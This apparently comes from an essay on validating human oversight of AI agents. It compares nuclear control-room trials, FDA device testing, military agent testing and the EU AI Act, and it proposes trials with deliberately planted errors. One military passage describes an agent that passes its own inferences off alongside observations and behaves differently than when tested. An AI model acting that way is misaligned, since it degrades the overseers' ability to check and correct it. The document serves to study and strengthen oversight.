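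The NRC asks for evidence that the operators can do the job. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), written by two NRC psychologists, describes the same kind of validation as a cornerstone of current practice. In 2026 the NRC finalised a new rule for advanced reactors. Under that rule, the depth of the review depends partly on whether a plant needs its operators to bring an accident under control or can rely entirely on its own systems. A similar distinction would make sense for AI agents. An agent whose every action the shop can reverse needs less proof of good oversight than one that sends out money.

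The nuclear procedure comes close to scoring a forecast, because the simulator trial should check what engineers assumed about how well operators would perform certain actions when they calculated the plant's risk. But the NRC doesn't ask for a rival forecast, or for a count of how many problems the task analysis got right. It also doesn't expect companies to repeat the full validation after a plant opens. They monitor performance instead, for example during regular simulator training. That seems reasonable for a control room that changes slowly, but an agent may get a new version within weeks. Under the guide, companies should also document how their trial differed from real operation, for example, that a simulator creates no conflict between safety and production. The shop's trial would have the same weakness, because no customers are waiting for the results.

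Makers of medical devices run smaller tests. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that they identify critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and watch representative users carry these out with the finished device under realistic conditions. Testers then ask the users about any mistakes and close calls. The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. Tests of that size are good for finding design faults, because a problem that affects one user in ten will show up at least once in 79% of them. They don't measure failure rates well, because even if all 15 people succeed, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

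A manufacturer's test of a medical device usually provides evidence that people can operate it correctly. If the device contains an AI whose advice doctors are supposed to question, the manufacturer has to include some wrong advice in the test to find out whether they do.

### Military command

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how much confidence those practices could justify in agents used for military command.

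One paper divides the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence and an argument that connects the two, and finds that the argument is the weak part. In one of its scenarios, an agent tracks a military situation from one officer's watch to the next. The agent passes on its own inferences along with its observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. The agent now behaves differently than it did when it passed the test, but its software hasn't changed, so no rule requires a new test.

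The proposed remedy is to make more limited claims and keep testing. Testers would assess an agent for one limited role, judge its whole sequence of actions as well as the final answer, and measure how much its results vary between identical runs. An authority outside the test organisation would usually decide whether to use it. Software would check actions with serious consequences against fixed rules before the agent could carry them out. Where several agents work together, testers would plant known faults where one agent hands work to another and track how far each fault spreads. Any remaining uncertainty would have an expiry condition and a named owner.

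These planted faults test the agents, not the officers who supervise them. Richard and colleagues call supervision the largest gap and conclude that, for now, promises of human oversight rest on "the presence of an operator rather than on evidence that oversight is exercised". They don't assess supervision themselves, because doing so requires human factors methods outside the practices they reviewed, and because nobody can say whether an officer trusts an agent too much without first measuring the agent's reliability. That second problem makes trust hard to judge, but it needn't delay a seeded-error trial, because the experimenters know which errors they planted.

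### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which would include an agent that screens job applicants but probably not the shop's coding agents. A legal scholar explained at a seminar reported by Langer and colleagues that oversight under the Act must take place while the system is in use and suit its risks, autonomy and setting. The overseer must be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output. The developer decides on suitable measures and either builds them in or leaves them to the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, that organisation must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

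The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for AI systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Neither article requires a trial with people to show that overseers catch errors. A company could appoint a trained recruiter, give her the authority to overrule the agent and warn her about automation bias, without learning how many of the agent's mistakes she notices. The seminar's participants did name suitable measures, such as how often overseers detect wrong outputs and override them. They left open how technical standards should spell out the legal duties, and how oversight should work for more autonomous agents. A standard that required a trial with deliberately planted errors, and a pass mark set in advance as in a nuclear simulator, would partly answer both questions.
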